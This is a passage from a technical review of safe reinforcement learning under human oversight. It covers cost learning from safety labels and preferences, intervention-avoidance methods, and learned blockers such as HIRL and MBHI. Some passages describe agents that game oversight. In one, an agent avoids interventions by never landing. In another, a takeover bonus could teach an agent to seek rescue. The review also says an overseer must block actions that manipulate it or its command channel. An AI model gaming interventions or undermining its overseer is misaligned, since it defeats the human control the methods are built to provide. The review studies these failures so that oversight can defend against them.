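| Car moving in a circle | 18.3 / 23.5 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 4,005 |
| Four-legged walker | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 4,657 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 5,735 |

Average violations stayed below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks, with a modest loss of reward in most of them. One average was 24.1, so some individual runs probably went over the limit. A simpler model, which directly estimated a budget and the cost of each step, failed to produce safe policies in several tasks. One reason may be that many combinations of costs and budget explain the same labels. For example, adding the same number to the budget and to every run's total cost changes none of the model's predictions.

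Low and Kumar also checked which steps received the most blame. Blame usually peaked in the five steps after the total reached 25, with smaller peaks near other violations. So the algorithm identified the step that broke the limit more clearly than the earlier violations that had counted toward it. One would expect this from labels that change only when a run crosses the limit. If a single event made a run unacceptable, the blame should peak close to that event.

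### Comparing two runs

People may find it easier to say which of two runs was safer than to judge either one alone. The usual way to turn such comparisons into costs is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring run A to run B depends only on the difference between their costs:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(C_B − C_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If both runs have the same cost, the probability that a person prefers run A is one half. If run B's cost is 2 higher, the probability is about 88 per cent. But adding 100 to both costs leaves the probability unchanged, so the agent cannot learn from comparisons alone where acceptable behaviour ends. A person may prefer a drive with one collision to a drive with three and still find both unacceptable.

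In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) therefore also collect a safe or unsafe label for each run. Their method, PbCRL, treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary run that lies exactly on the limit and has a learned cost of 0. A run should then get a negative cost if it is safe and a positive cost if it is unsafe.

They argue that this still underestimates danger, because the true costs are heavy-tailed. One accident often leads to others: a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in another dangerous position soon afterwards, so a few runs have enormous costs. The Bradley-Terry model is unlikely to reproduce these costs, because once it ranks a terrible run below the others with high confidence, assigning that run a still higher cost hardly improves the fit.

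This matters because the constraint applies to the average cost. Suppose nine runs each have a cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 200. The average is 29, well above a limit of 20. If the learned model gives the tenth run a cost of 40, it still ranks all ten runs correctly, but the average falls to 13 and the policy appears safe.

PbCRL counteracts this with a "dead zone", δ. For an unsafe run with estimated cost C, ordinary training maximises log σ(C), while PbCRL maximises log σ(C − δ). With δ = 1, a run just above the limit no longer counts as a good fit, so training keeps pushing its estimated cost up. At C = 1, for instance, the push grows from 0.27 to 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, unsafe runs end up with higher estimated costs than under ordinary training. The proof doesn't establish how large δ should be. In their tests, δ = 0.1 was too small, while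 δ = 2 made the agent too cautious.

PbCRL also encourages the learned costs to differ between runs, so that the agent gets a clearer signal about which behaviour to change. In one navigation task, the agent's final reward was 23.4 with this addition and 20.7 without it.

The researchers allowed 20,000 queries in each robot and driving task, 18,000 of them before the agent's training began. A program answered them using the true costs. The table shows three navigation tasks where a simulated robot had to avoid obstacles. Each collision added 1 to the cost, and the cost limit applied to a run of 1,000 steps.

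| Task (limit) | True costs known: reward / cost | PbCRL: reward / cost | Standard Bradley-Terry: reward / cost | RLSF: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push an object (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in all three tasks, while PbCRL always stayed within it. But the two were about equally good at classifying runs as safe or unsafe, and in the button task the standard model was slightly more accurate, at 82 per cent against 80. Accurate classification is therefore not enough to keep the agent within the limit if the constraint depends on how bad the worst runs are.

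The comparison with RLSF is less convincing. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor rewards to the long segments on which it received feedback in this comparison, but Chirra and colleagues had labelled single steps in the goal and pushing tasks. With those labels and a looser limit of 40, RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 in the goal task.

The heavy-tail argument also matters less for catastrophes, because their budget should be zero. Under that budget, a policy that averages 18.5 collisions is unsafe no matter how the collisions are spread over the runs.

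*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes another way to combine labels and comparisons. People compare segments only by how well the agent does its task, and separately label each segment as safe or unsafe. The method, PreSa, learns a policy directly from both kinds of feedback, without first estimating rewards or costs. In driving tests with real human feedback, its policy completed the task better and behaved safely more often than one learned by a method that estimates rewards and costs first.

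PreSa learns only from recordings, so its training causes no new accidents. But it needs examples of both safe and unsafe runs to learn the difference, and some agent must have produced the unsafe ones. RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL also need unsafe examples, so on a real road their labels could only help prevent later collisions.

### What remains when the agent avoids every intervention

Even if the overseer intervenes in time and the agent learns to behave so that nobody needs to stop it, the agent may still not do what the overseer wants. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) work out how much such an agent can know about its task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*.

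They describe a policy by its state-action visitation d(s, a), which is roughly the share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s. Early steps count for more because of the discount factor:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The visitations of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a polygon or a cube, but usually in many more dimensions. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the overseer intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's intervention rate is then

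I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The rate is a weighted sum of the visitations, so the policies with the lowest rate form a face of the polytope. A face can be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side.

For example, suppose a spacecraft has only one state and three actions: land, hover and crash. Its visitation consists of three shares, one for each action, that add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle with one pure action at each corner. If the overseer stops both hovering and crashing, only the "land" corner remains. If the overseer stops only crashing, the whole edge between "land" and "hover" remains, so a craft that hovers forever avoids interventions as well as one that lands.

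In general, if the best policy always has one definite action and the overseer objects to every other action, exactly one policy remains. If the overseer objects to only one bad action in one state, a large number of policies remain, and many of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. The agent can pick any of these policies when the difference is small, but it needs some other source of information when the difference is large. They also prove that no rule for picking a policy works for every task, because whenever at least two visitations remain, the rule's choice is not the best for some reward.

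An overseer who cares only about catastrophes is uninformative in this sense, because they never penalise behaviour that is poor but harmless. This is less serious for an agent that has a reward for its task. Pronovost and colleagues study agents whose true reward is unknown, whereas the car from the earlier sections earns reward for distance and so has a reason to drive rather than stand still. But its reward can also be incomplete, since the car could avoid every intervention and earn reward for every metre by driving round the same empty car park.

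An experiment with Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently, demonstrates the problem. The overseer intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. One of the methods tested, RLIF, penalises the agent for interventions and gives it no other information about the task. The agent learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

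Their own method, RIFT, also uses a prior policy π₀, which has some idea of the task but performs it badly. Such a policy might come from imitating a limited set of demonstrations. RIFT looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π, π₀))]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in state sₜ. The number ω determines how strongly this difference counts. If ω is very small, avoiding interventions comes first, and the prior policy decides among whatever is left.

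In the three-action example, suppose the prior policy lands with probability 0.4, hovers with probability 0.1 and crashes with probability 0.5. The overseer stops only crashes. RIFT removes crashing and keeps the ratio between the other two, so the agent lands with probability 0.8 and hovers with probability 0.2. Under RLIF, landing and hovering are equally good. RLIF uses a standard technique that favours random behaviour among equally good options, so it would choose each with probability 0.5.

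In one set of Lunar Lander tests, RIFT landed successfully in 99 per cent of runs and RLIF in 62 per cent. When the overseer reacted 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99 per cent and RLIF in only 1 per cent. Even when the overseer missed 99 per cent of the steps that needed intervention, RIFT succeeded in 95 per cent. RIFT's results show that the agent can learn its task from poor supervision, but training is not safe when the overseer misses that many dangers.

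RIFT depends on what its prior policy contributes. It did not noticeably improve a prior policy that had learned only from interventions and had a success rate of nearly 50 per cent. It also learned nothing about dangers that neither the overseer nor the prior policy covered. When the overseer checked only the craft's horizontal movement, some of RIFT's landings ended in crashes. Without any demonstrations, even mediocre ones, there may be no prior policy to start from, and the agent then has to rely on its reward to choose between actions.

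All these overseers were simulated. By default, they intervened when the agent's action was worse than the best available action by more than a fixed amount. Measurements by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people don't intervene this way. The quality of the current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, but when they did, the robot had made little or no progress over the preceding steps. People may react more directly to an approaching collision, but a simulated overseer who judges each action separately is a doubtful substitute for a person watching a robot.

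### Learning from imperfect corrections

Another way to make up for missing information is to let the person steer after intervening. These takeovers are often clumsy, so Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, uses them as hints about what to try rather than as perfect examples. The agent receives its ordinary task reward plus a small bonus b for each step in which the person was in control, and it imitates the person's actions to a limited extent.

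A simple bonus would have a bad side effect. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards from later steps to earlier ones, so the mistake that prompted the takeover would also become more valuable. The agent could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of how good an action is. The task estimate Q_task ignores the bonus. The optimistic estimate, which guides the agent's behaviour, has the target

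r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

during a takeover, and the same target without b at other times. The bonus therefore raises the value of the person's own action but is not passed back to the steps before it. When the researchers used a single estimate instead, performance fell as they increased the bonus. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus also loses its influence on training.

Four people then supervised simulated robots with six methods. Q-OIL succeeded most often and needed the fewest interventions, while RLIF did not learn the tasks within the allotted steps. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts, while a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never completed the task. These tests measured success and human effort but not harm. They support using corrections to learn a task, but they don't show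 whether the same bonus is wise when a person takes over one step before a catastrophe.

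## How does an imitator of the human overseer work?

An overseer who checks every proposed action can stop a harmful one in time, but has to keep watching for as long as the agent is learning. An agent that chooses its actions with a deep neural network may need millions of steps to master even a simple video game. HIRL therefore uses a person only at the beginning. Saunders and colleagues store the person's decisions, train a blocker to predict them, and then let the blocker take over from the person.

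The scheme also applies to non-physical dangers. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders suggests using HIRL for a chatbot that occasionally produces offensive replies. A reviewer could block such a reply before the user receives it, without knowing the ideal reply.

### One step of Pong

At each step, the agent is in a state s and proposes an action a. The proposal goes to the overseer before it reaches the environment:

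1. The overseer looks at s and a and decides whether the action would be catastrophic.
2. If it would not, the environment receives a and the agent receives the usual reward, R(s, a).
3. If it would, the environment receives a safe replacement action a*. The agent receives a penalty r* instead of R(s, a*), the reward that the replacement action earned.
4. In both cases, the system stores s and a with a label y, which is 1 if the overseer blocked the action and 0 otherwise.

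In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the forbidden zone is at the bottom of the screen. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans about HIRL, goes through two steps. In the first, the agent chooses "down" while there is room below the paddle. The overseer allows this, so the paddle moves down and the system stores the picture of the screen, the action "down" and the label 0. The paddle is now just above the zone, and the agent chooses "down" again. The overseer blocks the action and sends "up" instead, so the paddle moves away from the zone. The agent gets the penalty, and the system stores the new picture with "down" and the label 1.

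The penalty applies to "down", the action the agent proposed, even though the paddle moved up. The agent can therefore learn not to propose "down" near the zone without ever entering it.

The overseer has to act only when something is wrong. Any action the overseer doesn't object to is labeled safe, so most labels take no effort beyond watching. But if the overseer's attention lapses, a catastrophic action goes unblocked and also enters the training data as a safe example. In two of their three games, Saunders and colleagues cleaned the labels by hand, reviewing recorded episodes for frames where the trained blocker's output differed from the stored label.

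### Training the blocker

The blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. It receives the proposed action and a picture of the screen, and produces a score p between 0 and 1. A higher score means the overseer is more likely to block the action. The action has to be part of the input because "down" can be dangerous and "up" harmless on the same screen.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one stored example is

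loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the overseer blocked an action and the network gives it a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the network gives it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so confident errors add far more to the loss than slight ones.

The blocker and the agent can use different inputs. In Pong, the agent received a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels, while the blocker received a colour image of 105 by 80. The Pong blocker was very small, with two convolutional layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. The blockers for the other two games had four convolutional layers of 16 filters and two layers of 20 units.

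Catastrophes are rare in the data. In Pong, the overseer labelled about 120 of them, or one in every 166 observations. A blocker that classified every action as safe would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would prevent no catastrophes. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues therefore weighted the examples so that the blocked actions as a group counted as much as the allowed ones.

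### Where to set the threshold

The system blocks an action if the network's score for that action exceeds a threshold θ. Lowering θ reduces misses but increases false alarms.

An obvious choice would be θ = 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. But a miss is a catastrophe, while a false alarm usually costs the agent only a little reward. Suppose p is an accurate probability, a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. Blocking is then the better choice if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so the threshold should be

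θ = F / (F + M)

If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, θ is about 0.001. If no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss, θ is zero, and the blocker stops almost everything.

Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at the catastrophes they had already collected, aiming to miss none of them, rather than by calculating it from such harms. For example, if the lowest score of any recorded catastrophe is 0.08, a threshold of 0.05 catches them all, but it also blocks every safe action that scores above 0.05. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and gradually raising it until the agent can learn the task.

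This procedure makes misses rare among known catastrophes, but a small collection of examples gives little evidence about rare errors. Even if a blocker catches all of 120 independent test examples, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The researchers held back only part of their examples for testing, so the possible error is even larger. Running the blocker for a long time gives much stronger evidence. According to Evans, the Pong blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe in ten million frames.

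Evans also plots the blocker's scores for one game of about 1,000 frames against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The human overseer had never let the paddle closer than 20 units, so the training data contained no smaller distances. The blocker should block "down" just above 20 units but allow it from about 23 upwards, where blocking would restrict the agent needlessly. Below 20, it still blocked every "down", though with decreasing scores. It also blocked most "up" actions there, which is pointless because "up" is the way out. The blocker had evidently not learned the complete rule, but its errors were in a region the agent could not reach while the blocker was working.

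An overcautious blocker can lower the agent's score. In these early results, the blocked agent ended with a slightly lower Pong score than an agent that received penalties but was free to enter the zone. The unblocked agent caused hundreds of catastrophes during training, so avoiding them seems worth the slightly lower score.

### What happens to a blocked action

The overseer recognises catastrophic actions and chooses safe ones to replace them, so a complete imitator would learn to do both. Saunders and colleagues trained their blocker only to recognise catastrophes and used simpler methods to replace actions, because they thought learning the replacements was unlikely to change their conclusions.

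One such method is fixed replacement, where a person decides in advance which action to send instead. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, the system sent the agent's action with "fire" removed, so "move left and fire" became "move left". A person could also specify a different replacement for each type of situation.

The other method is action pruning. When the blocker rejects an action, that action isn't sent to the environment. The agent gets a penalty and has to choose again from the same state until it proposes an action the blocker accepts. The researchers used pruning in Road Runner, a game in which a bird has to escape from a coyote and no single action is always safe.

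Pruning every action would leave the agent stuck, so Saunders and colleagues never block the action with the lowest score, even if it is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and the available actions score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the agent can still take the one that scores 0.2. This lets the game continue, but the blocker no longer guarantees safety in such a state, because it allows an action that it classifies as dangerous.

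*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares methods that replace an unsafe action, project it onto the closest safe action, or mask all unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Sending "up" in Pong is a replacement. Removing "fire" is closer to a projection because it keeps the agent's movement. Masking would require a human overseer to judge every available action. Pruning saves much of that work because the overseer judges only the actions the agent proposes.

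In Krasowski and colleagues' own tests, which included stabilizing a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), replacing unsafe actions performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals also improved training. This is encouraging for HIRL, which combines replacement with a penalty. However, they checked actions with a mathematical model of the system, so their results support replacing unsafe actions but don't show whether a learned blocker is reliable.

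Pruning is also used with newer kinds of agents, such as those that operate a computer on a user's behalf. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for these agents in which a separate AI model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. If the model classifies the action as unsafe or unrelated to the instruction, the system blocks it, and the agent proposes another from the same state. Unlike the agent in HIRL, this agent also receives a short written explanation of what was wrong. The guardrail works from a prompt instead of imitating one overseer's recorded verdicts.

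Pruning works only if the environment stays as it is while the agent reconsiders. A web page usually does, and researchers can pause a video game, but a car keeps moving. Krasowski and colleagues note that when there is no time to work out which actions are safe, a prepared failsafe action is the only feasible option.

### Handing over

HIRL has three phases. In the experiments, a human overseer first watched a new agent for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so the overseer had time to react. The researchers then paused the game, trained the blocker and set its threshold. Finally, the blocker took over from the human for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at the usual speed for such experiments.

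The human should keep overseeing the agent until the blocker does well on labelled examples it was not trained on. The blocker then takes over permanently. Removing it once the agent behaves well would be dangerous, because the agent can still choose a random action or forget what it has learned. As long as the blocker works, it prevents these lapses from causing a catastrophe.

In the 2020 interview, Saunders is less confident about this handover. If an agent reaches some situations only late in its training, either a person must watch the whole time or the system must detect the new situations and call the person back.

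### Results in three Atari games

The researchers specified one type of catastrophe for each game. They used two learning algorithms: A3C, which adjusts a policy directly, and Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Algorithm | After a block | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | A3C | "Up" replaces the action | No catastrophes |
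| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN | The same action without "fire" | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | A3C | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died once every 200 frames. HIRL reduced this 50-fold, to once every 10,000 frames. That still amounts to about 100 deaths in a million frames, mostly because the ways of dying in Road Runner are more varied than the ways of entering a strip of the screen.

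Saunders and colleagues did not find that blocking made the games harder to learn. Their agents improved faster than agents that received only penalties, and earned more reward overall. Blocking could have slowed learning because, when the overseer replaces an action, the next state no longer follows from the agent's choice, which in effect changes the game's rules. The ban on shooting the barriers also prevented agents from shooting a narrow slit in a barrier and attacking from behind it. This tactic can be useful, but the Double DQN agents did not appear to use it even when they were free to.

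The success in Space Invaders depended on varying where the agent started. By default, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the overseer had nothing to label there. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples this way would have taken 70 hours. They instead started some episodes in the centre and some on the right, which reduced the time to about four hours, in which the overseer labelled roughly 40,000 frames.

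The episode shows a weakness of learning from interventions. An agent that quickly learns to avoid one danger can also avoid the places where the overseer would have labelled other dangers. Moving the agent to a new starting position solved this in a video game, but doing the same with a real car would be harder to justify if the new position were more dangerous.

The experiments in Pong and Space Invaders show that the whole procedure can work, from the first human decision to the end of training, but they did not test whether it can learn a difficult concept of danger. The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that were easy to recognise, and a short program could have enforced the rule in Pong.

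### Using the blocker with another agent

The blocker uses only the state and the proposed action, not the agent's value estimates, network or exploration method. The same blocker can therefore oversee an agent with a completely different learning algorithm, as long as the task and available actions are the same. Researchers often try many versions of an agent, and reusing the blocker saves them from repeating the human oversight phase each time.

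Saunders and colleagues trained the blocker in Pong while a person oversaw one A3C agent. They then used it with A3C agents that had different networks and settings, and with a Double DQN agent. It stopped every catastrophe and did not prevent the agents from mastering the game.

The blocker was also tested on an A3C agent that sought out catastrophes because it had previously trained on a modified version of Pong that rewarded entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped all of this agent's attempts too. This was a harder test than using another ordinary agent, because an agent that keeps heading for the zone gives the blocker many more chances to fail.

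This is still a limited test against an adversary, because the agent's earlier training rewarded it for entering the zone, not for finding gaps in this particular blocker. Pong also has few gaps to find, since the danger depends almost entirely on the paddle's height and direction. Evans describes the blocker as a module that researchers can wrap around any agent, but warns about distribution shift. A new agent may visit states that the original agent never reached, and in a richer environment the blocker could misjudge them.

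### When the scheme can work

An overseer can prevent every catastrophe only if the environment leaves enough time to react. The overseer in Pong needed 0.8 seconds on average to process one observation. A car that makes ten decisions a second allows only a tenth of a second for each. Slowing down the environment solves this in a game but isn't possible on a road, and even on a computer it may make learning too slow. A safety driver does not judge each decision separately, but Saunders points out in the interview that even they can find it difficult to notice a problem and intervene in time.

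The catastrophe must also be locally avoidable, because the scheme changes only the agent's next action. An overseer can partly compensate for this limit by leaving a safety margin, blocking well before an action becomes dangerous. Evans compares such margins to health and safety rules. They also help when the overseer makes mistakes, and they may make the blocker's task easier, since "stay well away from the edge" can be simpler to learn than the exact position of the edge. However, they leave the agent less room to explore.

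A safe replacement action must be available in every state the agent can reach, so the agent has to start inside the feasible zone and stay there. This condition is easy to meet in Pong because "up" always moves the paddle away from the forbidden zone. On a road, braking is often the right replacement, but it may cause a collision if a lorry is following too closely.

The overseer must also be able to block any action that would harm or manipulate the overseer, or interfere with the channel that carries the overseer's commands to the agent. Saunders mentions this condition in the interview for cases where the human is part of the agent's environment. The blocker must also detect catastrophes almost perfectly, including ones that differ from its examples. In the three Atari games, catastrophes occurred right at the start, so the overseer could collect examples early. A danger that appears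 only after weeks of training would require weeks of oversight or another source of examples.

### Forerunners and descendants

The plan for HIRL goes back to *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Two of the paper's four authors also worked on HIRL. The paper describes a program that sits between agent and environment and controls which actions, states and rewards get through. In one example, an agent walks on a grid with pits of lava. If it tries to step into the lava, the program leaves it where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or less.

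On a small grid, the program can store every blocked combination of state and action in a table. Once the agent has attempted each catastrophic action, the table is complete and the person can leave. When there are too many states to list, the paper's appendix proposes replacing the table with a classifier trained on the person's decisions. The person leaves if the classifier passes a test on examples held back from training.

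Abel and colleagues also show that an overseer with only approximate knowledge can be useful. Suppose the overseer's estimates of how good each action is are never wrong by more than β. If it blocks every action that seems more than 2β worse than the best, the best action always remains available, and the overseer blocks every action that is actually more than 4β worse. If β is 5, for example, every action the agent can still take is within 20 points of the best. The overseer can therefore block a catastrophic action without knowing exact values, as long as that action is much worse than the alternatives.

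Their experiments used a program instead of a human overseer. In a simplified version of Pong, the program blocked every action that would have taken the paddle over a speed limit. Across 400,000 actions, an agent without this protection had total returns around five times worse than one with it. HIRL's contribution was to use human overseers and test a blocker trained on their decisions.

In a different forerunner, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained a safety network to classify pictures of the road in a car-racing game as safe or unsafe. When the network's score fell below a threshold, a separate driving policy took control until the car was out of danger. The policy replaces a series of actions instead of one, so the system can recover from situations where a single correction would not be enough.

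The safety system reduced the average number of accidents per 15,000 frames from 67 to 47 early in training, and from 44.5 to 23.3 in the last two thirds of training. The cars could eventually complete tracks accident-free, with or without the system. But the method depended on demonstrations. The driving policy that took control had learned from two hours of human driving, and an instructor had deliberately driven at and beyond the edge of the road to provide unsafe examples.

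Recent systems for real robots also learn from interventions, but use what they learn differently. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand while an operator used a foot pedal to take over. Their system, WHIRL, learns to predict the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. It does not block actions that have a high probability. Instead, it trains the agent to prefer actions with a high value of

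J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the probability that the episode will end, p̂ the probability of a takeover and u the model's uncertainty. The agent thus learns to stay away from situations in which the operator would probably step in.

Without the takeover term, the agent took longer to reach the point where the operator rarely intervened. The researchers tested this on two tasks, with one operator and one training run for each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also warn that the predictions reflect the habits of the person who supplied the labels. A blocker has the same limitation, but in WHIRL the operator can still stop a dangerous action when a prediction is wrong.

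*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the overseer's decisions. Its scheduler, a program that allocates control of a robot arm, can leave the agent in charge, move the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a sequence of programmed movements. It learns the value of each option from the task reward, minus a small penalty for using assistance. It also regularly leaves the agent in charge for a period, regardless of the estimated values. Otherwise it might keep choosing reliable assistance, and its estimates would never reflect the agent's improvement.

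Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, people intervened at an average rate of 0.77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in a system that relied on human corrections. But the scheduler learns which option leads to success, not which actions a person would find unacceptable, so it isn't penalised for a knock that damages something if the task still succeeds. Lin and colleagues therefore keep a person ready to override the robot, whereas in HIRL human oversight ends after 4.5 hours.

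## How can danger be stopped before it becomes unavoidable?

HIRL works only for locally avoidable catastrophes, meaning those that can still be prevented by changing the action just before them. MBHI, which Xu and colleagues published four years later, intervenes several steps earlier, so it also covers catastrophes that can't be prevented at the last step.

Their two tasks with a puck and a barrier, mentioned earlier, show how much earlier that can be. In PuckWorld-H, the puck can stop from top speed in a single step, but in PuckWorld-L it needs 12 to 13. If v is the top speed and b the largest deceleration, the stopping distance in PuckWorld-L is

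v² / (2b) = 0.025² / (2 × 0.002) ≈ 0.156

If an overseer in PuckWorld-L blocks an action only when the next step would touch the barrier, a puck at top speed is at most 0.025 units from the barrier when the overseer reacts. That is about a sixth of the distance the puck needs to stop, so even with full braking it hits the barrier at more than 90 per cent of its top speed.

A puck that doesn't brake covers its stopping distance in v/(2b) steps, where v is its speed and b is the speed it would lose per step by braking. At top speed that is 6.25 steps, and the puck moves one more step before the next check, so looking eight steps ahead is enough to stop it in time. Braking takes up to 13 steps, but the puck covers less ground with each one.

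For the car at 50 km/h with ten decisions a second, the same calculation gives about 11 steps on a dry road and about 19 in the rain. A look-ahead that is long enough for a dry road can therefore be too short for a wet one.

### How MBHI checks an action

MBHI combines two ensembles of neural networks. The networks in the first, called blockers, are all trained on the same person's labels, and each estimates the probability that a given state is catastrophic. The networks in the second, called dynamics models, predict the next state from the current state and action.

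Before the agent acts, the system simulates what would happen if it carried on with its current policy. The dynamics models predict the state that would follow the proposed action, the policy chooses an action for that predicted state, the models predict the next state, and so on for H steps. This simulated sequence is called a rollout. The blockers score every predicted state, and the system averages their scores. If there are n blockers and the i-th gives state s the probability pᵢ(s), the average is

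p̄(s) = [p₁(s) + p₂(s) + … + pₙ(s)] / n

The danger of the proposed action is the highest average anywhere in the rollout:

P = max p̄(ŝ), over the H predicted states ŝ

The system blocks the action if P, the maximum score over the predicted steps, exceeds a threshold θ. It uses the maximum because a single catastrophic state makes the rollout unacceptable, and an average could miss that state. If nine predicted states score 0 and the tenth scores 1, their average is only 0.1.

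For example, suppose the puck in PuckWorld-L is 0.19 units from the barrier, travelling towards it at top speed, and its current policy is to keep going. The first seven predicted states are outside the barrier and score close to 0. The eighth is inside it and scores 0.99, so the system blocks the action. The puck needs about 0.156 units to stop, so it can still stop before reaching the barrier.

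The system must now find a safe action. In HIRL's version of Pong, "up" was always the right replacement, but a moving puck may have to brake, turn, or do both for several steps. MBHI therefore uses model-predictive control. The planner simulates many action sequences in the dynamics models, compares their predicted results and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. At the next step, it plans again from the agent's actual state, so a small prediction error does not spoil the whole manoeuvre.

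Xu and colleagues' printed formula for this planner adds the catastrophe probability to the objective, which would give higher scores to actions more likely to hit the barrier. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the planner is meant to find safe actions and should subtract that probability.

The planner relies on the same models as the check. If the dynamics models overestimate how well the puck brakes, the check may detect danger too late, and the planner may choose a manoeuvre that does not work. A fixed replacement action such as "up" is cruder but does not depend on these models.

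### Why the person labels only the present state

Under HIRL, an overseer in PuckWorld-L would have to decide whether letting the puck keep going is still acceptable at its current speed and distance. The overseer would need to judge the puck's braking distance well, and the blocker would have to learn to do the same from the overseer's decisions.

In MBHI, the person judges only whether the current state is unacceptable. The dynamics models predict which actions lead to such states, so the person does not need to know how fast the puck brakes. If the researchers replaced the puck with a heavier one, the labels for touching the barrier would stay correct, and only the dynamics models would need new data.

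A network can learn to predict motion from ordinary experience, without human judgement, because each step the agent takes provides one example of a state, an action and the state that followed.

A person can label a state only after someone or something has been in it, so they can't label a collision until one has happened. In HIRL, the overseer labels an action before the agent carries it out, so the blocker gets examples of catastrophic actions without any catastrophes. With state labels, a person can avoid the need for a collision by labelling earlier states as unacceptable, such as any state in which the car is within a metre of a pedestrian. But someone then has to choose the margin, and the car has to come that close at least a few times.

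### A threshold close to one

Saunders and colleagues set HIRL's threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe they had collected. Xu and colleagues used thresholds between 0.96 and 0.99. According to the formula θ = F / (F + M) from the previous section, a threshold of 0.96 is right if a false alarm is 24 times as bad as a miss, but for catastrophes a miss should be worse than a false alarm.

The formula applies to a single decision based on an accurate probability, and MBHI's decisions differ in two ways. First, the system takes the highest of up to ten scores, so it has up to ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless state had a 2 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a ten-step rollout would cause a false alarm 18 per cent of the time. A high threshold keeps this rate down.

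The other difference is that if the system fails to detect a danger at one step, it can still detect it at the next. With a look-ahead of ten steps in PuckWorld-L, where eight are enough, it can miss the barrier twice and still stop the puck in time. This helps against random errors, but not much if the blockers were not trained on that kind of barrier, because they will probably miss it at every step.

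Averaging the blockers' scores also makes the system less cautious when they disagree. Suppose four of five blockers give a state a probability of 1 of being catastrophic and the fifth gives it 0.7. The average is 0.94, so a system with a threshold of 0.96 lets the action through. A more cautious design would use the highest score in the ensemble, but it would raise more false alarms.

A threshold this high is reasonable for a barrier, since the puck is either touching it or not, and a well-trained network can give scores very close to 0 or 1. It seems much riskier for something like tailgating. If the person judges borderline cases inconsistently, the blockers' scores for those cases should fall somewhere in the middle and would rarely reach 0.96.

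### What the simulations showed

Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated tasks, including the two with the puck. They set the look-ahead to one step for one task, eight for another and ten for the other three. MBHI caused fewer catastrophes and learned from less experience than the methods they compared it with, which included an extended version of HIRL.

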